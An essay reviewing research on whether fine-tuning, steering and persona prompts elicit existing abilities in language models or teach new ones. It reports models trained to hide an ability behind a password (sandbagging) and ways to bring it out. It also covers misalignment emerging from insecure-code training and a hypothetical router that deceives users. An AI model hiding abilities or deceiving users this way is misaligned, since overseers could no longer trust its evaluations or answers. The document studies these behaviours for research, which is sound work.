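*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) calls selecting an existing ability "eliciting" and adding a new one "teaching". Eliciting should need only a very small intervention, and a few examples should work almost as well as thousands. It should not produce abilities the model lacks, however strong the intervention. Teaching should need a larger intervention or more examples as the amount the model has to learn grows.

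Suppose a company has 1,000 products, and each product's code is equally likely to be any of 1,000 numbers. Nothing in pre-training hints at the codes, so a model that learns all of them has to take in

$$1{,}000 \times \log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

Twice as many products would need twice as many bits, but a habit such as working through a problem before answering could need only a few bits if the model can already do it.

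The difference also matters for safety, because if a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, someone with a handful of examples and a rented processor may be able to bring it out.

### Thirteen trained numbers

The smallest rank-1 LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model still has about 3 million numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method they call TinyLoRA:

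$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_i v_i P_i\right)V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original matrix $W$ and describe the strongest directions in which it acts. The main experiments use two of these directions. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many of the model's matrices can share.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train 13 such numbers for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and report that accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as the text "Think step by step, please". A method for solving word problems doesn't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had nearly all of it.

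The size of the gain is less certain. In the paper's larger comparison, the same untrained model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K, which leaves a gain of under 4 points. The figures for the untrained and the fully trained model in that comparison come from an earlier paper, and a different prompt or answer format could explain a gap of 12 points between two scores for one model. If so, much of the 15-point gain may come from learning the format. The gains on harder tests are more convincing:

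| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from training the whole model, and 196 gave 87 percent.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that only the style had to change, perhaps toward longer answers. One test would be to ask the model for longer answers before this training and measure how much of the gain appears. Larger models also needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, as we'd expect if they have more to select from.

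Another possibility is that the update selected memorized solutions instead of a general skill. Qwen models may have been exposed to similar problems in pre-training, and they responded to tiny updates much more than Llama models did. With 100 trained numbers, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 74 percent on GSM8K, while a Llama model of the same size reached 60 percent. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether training 13 numbers could bring out a skill in another field.

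Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse with small updates, reaching 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120. The researchers attribute this to the many details of wording in a worked solution, which the model has to fit even though they don't affect whether the answer is right. Training with a reward uses only whether each attempt succeeded. So if a tiny update is enough, the ability was almost certainly there already, but the need for a large update could mean either that the model is learning a new ability or that it is only storing irrelevant details of the examples.

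### Facts the model never had

New facts are the clearest case of something a model has to learn. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory and varied how many training examples contained facts the model didn't already have. The models learned those examples significantly more slowly than examples that matched facts they already had. Once they had learned the new facts, they also gave more false answers to other questions, and the increase was proportional to the number of new facts learned.

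*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work on why this happens. One finding is that a model that has learned a new fact gives the words of that answer a higher probability even in unrelated contexts. Another is that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions as it learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples. If it learned to answer confidently when it couldn't have known the answer, it may keep doing so. An operator who trains this year's tax rates into an adapter should therefore also test questions unrelated to the new rates.

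It is harder to say which procedures a model has to learn. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pre-training. This fits the idea that training after pre-training mostly elicits abilities the model already has. But they also cite earlier work by Donoway and colleagues, in which small pre-trained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. Both findings could be true, since a model may need a lot of training to learn a new procedure.

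A single change can also add one ability and select another. In SkillsBench's flood-risk task, the skill supplied the statistical method, and the model could already code. Li and Chen's search agent did as well with the wrong skill as with the right one, so the skill probably selected a habit the model already had. An expert persona adds no facts, which is one reason not to expect it to make answers more accurate.

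### Why a better score can't settle the question

Suppose a model's score on a tax benchmark rises from 20 to 80 percent after fine-tuning. The model may have learned tax law, or it may have already known the law and learned to write its answers in the expected form. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model can have the same starting score whether it lacks an ability or has it but isn't showing it. Either teaching the ability or eliciting it can then raise the score.

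They propose measuring how much useful information the model takes in during training. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of bits needed to encode the right answer to example $i$, based on the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. A right answer to which the model gives a probability of 50 percent costs 1 bit, and one at 3 percent costs about 5. Let $L$ be the average cost of new test examples after training. The excess description length is

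$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i - L)$$

Two hypothetical models each train on 100 examples, starting at 5 bits per answer and finishing at 1. The first gets down to 1 bit after two examples, so its excess over that final level is 2 × 4 = 8 bits. The second improves evenly, so its excess averages about 2 bits per example, or 200 bits over the whole run. Tests before and after training would give the two models the same results, but the second took in 25 times as much information.

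Using this measure, *Bits That Count* finds that a few bits from a single example can often produce much of a model's best performance when the model already had the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap left by pre-training. Half is the best case, and closing the rest of the gap might require new learning or only a harder kind of selection.

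The measure has limits too. A model that only needs to learn the answer format also improves sharply over the first few examples, so researchers have to separate this early jump from later changes in performance. The measure also requires a record of a training run, which a prompt or a steering vector doesn't have.

A model can have an ability even if an attempt to bring it out fails. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out this known ability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, putting examples in the prompt or writing the start of the answer worked fairly well, and activation steering was ineffective. So if a steering vector doesn't make a model better at tax returns, the vector may have failed to bring out an ability the model has. However, these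 models had learned to hide their abilities, and an ability that hasn't been suppressed may be easier to bring out.

### One preference direction for six personas

The same question applies to personas. The prompt "You are Gaston" is too short to contain the character, so the model must draw on what it learned about him in pre-training. The model might have separate internal machinery for each persona, or it might use the same machinery for all of them with different inputs.

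Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied this through the tasks that personas choose. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, such as a maths problem and a short story, and had it pick one to complete. They used its choices to score how strongly it preferred each task. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the scores. Its weights form a direction in the residual stream, which they call the preference vector. The probe's predictions for tasks it hadn't been trained on correlated with the scores at 0.87.

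The researchers trained the probe only on the default assistant, then tested it on six prompted personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that claims to have experiences, and an evil character called Damien Kross. Kross's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), so a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have predicted them badly. Instead, its predictions correlated weakly but positively with his preferences (0.24).

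Steering had a much stronger effect. When a persona had to choose between two tasks, the researchers added the preference vector to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other. At the highest strength shown, 6 percent of the average length of an activation, the personas picked the task with the vector added about 95 percent of the time and the other about 5 percent. The difference between these rates averaged 90 percentage points and ranged from 81 to 96 across the six personas. Steering only one task produced about half that difference.

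The vector might simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. Gilg and colleagues tested this by offering Kross one harmful task and one harmless one. If the vector increased obedience to the prompt, it should have pushed him toward the harmful task whichever one they steered. Instead, he chose whichever task the vector favoured, including the harmless one. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier message made little difference. The probability of choosing the steered task then ranged from 10 to 90 percent, compared with 6 to 94 percent when the prompt and the tasks were in the same message.

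These tests rule out simple obedience, but the vector could still represent which task to do rather than how much the persona likes it. The researchers accept that they haven't excluded every explanation of this kind. Their best evidence against it comes from a test with no choice between tasks, in which they gave the model finished answers to harmful and harmless requests and read the probe at the end of each. The probe scored harmful answers 4.52 points lower than harmless ones with the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher with Kross. A similar probe on a separate text-reading model did not show this reversal, so the conversation's content alone probably doesn't explain it.

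In Gemma, a persona prompt seems to change what the model's existing preference mechanism favours. Personas share this mechanism only partly, since every probe was biased toward the persona it was trained on.

Personas trained into the weights gave mixed results. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's default assistant also predicted the preferences of personas that Maiya and colleagues had trained into that model. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, probes hardly transferred in either direction (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). Fine-tuning may have built a partly separate set of preferences. However, the comparison figures of 0.4 to 0.7 come from prompted personas in Gemma, so the difference in model could also explain the gap. And if the sadist's preferences were strongly opposed to the assistant's, as they largely were when compared by topic, a correlation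 near zero could still indicate some sharing, as it did with Kross. A prompted sadist in the same Qwen model would be a better comparison.

The preference vector also did not steer Qwen's choices the way it steered Gemma's, so the strongest result comes from one 27-billion-parameter model.

### When the voice changes more than the choice

A steered model may sound generous without giving anything away. Sun and Zhang (*Persona Vectors in Games*, 2026) tested this in economic games, where each answer includes a decision and the reasons for it. They made an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas, given under prompts that called for either selfless or self-interested advice. In the Dictator Game, a player gets $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. The unsteered model gave $15 on average, and at a steering strength of 3 it gave $55.

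The reasons the model gave also changed. In this game, the word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per answer without steering and 1.1 times at a steering strength of 3. Steering in the opposite direction raised the use of "utility" from 0.2 to 1.5 times per answer. The researchers made the vector from the model's own prompted answers, so it most likely brought out generous behaviour that a prompt could also have produced.

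The model's words and decisions did not always change by the same amount. In one game, the model had previously cost the other player $100 and could now pay compensation. As the strength rose from 0 to 5, the altruism ratings that another language model gave its words tripled, but the amount it offered rose by only half. Some of this gap may come from incoherence, which increased at the highest strengths.

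A forgiveness vector produced a clearer conflict between the model's words and its actions. In the Trust Game, a player sends money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The model played with a partner who had kept everything the last time. With more steering, the model's answers sounded more forgiving, but it sent less money. It often described a payment of around $30 as a careful step toward rebuilding trust. Without steering, it was more likely to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and mention how much it could gain by investing.

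Arguably, a forgiving but sensible person would send a small payment after a betrayal. But rating the text alone would have missed that the amount fell. This is a problem for the many studies that measure a persona only by having a language model grade how the answers sound. The games have a similar but smaller limitation, because no real money changes hands and the decision is just another part of the text. A stronger test would use an agent that can make payments.

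Sun and Zhang also made a vector for expecting altruism from others, which changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the ordinary altruism vector did. Trust and generosity are therefore at least partly separate in this model, so an operator who wants both may need two vectors.

### What a persona is

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described a chatbot's character as a role the model plays. In the strictest version of this idea, the model remains a pure text predictor after post-training, and the assistant is the character that the chat format makes likely.

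Some results count against that strict version. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat format. A pure predictor should continue the list, but the model always changed the subject, even with no assistant in the text. Their coin-toss experiment also counts against the strict version. Post-trained models also contain some internal features that their base versions lack, though these made up less than 1 percent of the features in one study they cite.

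Their own account, the persona selection model, allows for such changes because it holds that post-training also refines the character it selects. It treats each training example as evidence about what kind of character would give that answer. Insecure code that nobody asked for suggests a malicious programmer, but if the user explicitly asks for it, the same code suggests only someone who follows instructions. When researchers trained models on the same code with explicit requests for it, the models did not become broadly misaligned, which is hard to explain by the content of the answers alone.

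A 2023 experiment by Lukas Berglund and colleagues shows both selection and learning in one persona. They trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model could already write German, but it had to learn the link between the name and the language.

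The persona selection model's main weakness is that it can explain almost any result afterwards. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then said it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a model trying and failing to portray a consistent character. They may be right, but if humanlike behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour counts as a poor portrayal, neither kind of behaviour can do much to refute it. Predictions made in advance, as with the insecure code, are much better evidence.

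Some critics think that the model has goals of its own and only wears the assistant as a mask. They often draw it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. Goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a persona, because networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, without human games to imitate. Gilg and colleagues looked for a pull toward the assistant's preferences in every persona, which would be one possible sign of something shared beneath them, and found none. But their test could only detect preferences similar to those of the personas they measured, so it could have missed an underlying agent with quite different preferences.

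Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple "router" chooses which persona should speak. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those games. Neither Alice nor Bob would be lying in the second case, but the system as a whole would still deceive the user. Users would get the same answer either way, so researchers could distinguish the two cases only by examining the model's activations.

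Another objection is that the list of personas may not be fixed. People form a view of who they are partly by thinking about what they have done, and a model with records of its own past behaviour might likewise develop a character that appears nowhere in its training data. These experiments don't test this because they all use characters that researchers described in advance.

Marks and colleagues expect that one of the reasons supporting their account will weaken as developers spend more on post-training, because more training gives a model more opportunity to learn things from scratch. Their impression is that the account didn't become less useful during 2025, but they didn't measure this. Researchers could measure it by tracking the size of the smallest update that can reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning, which should grow if reinforcement learning starts to build abilities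 that pre-training didn't supply.
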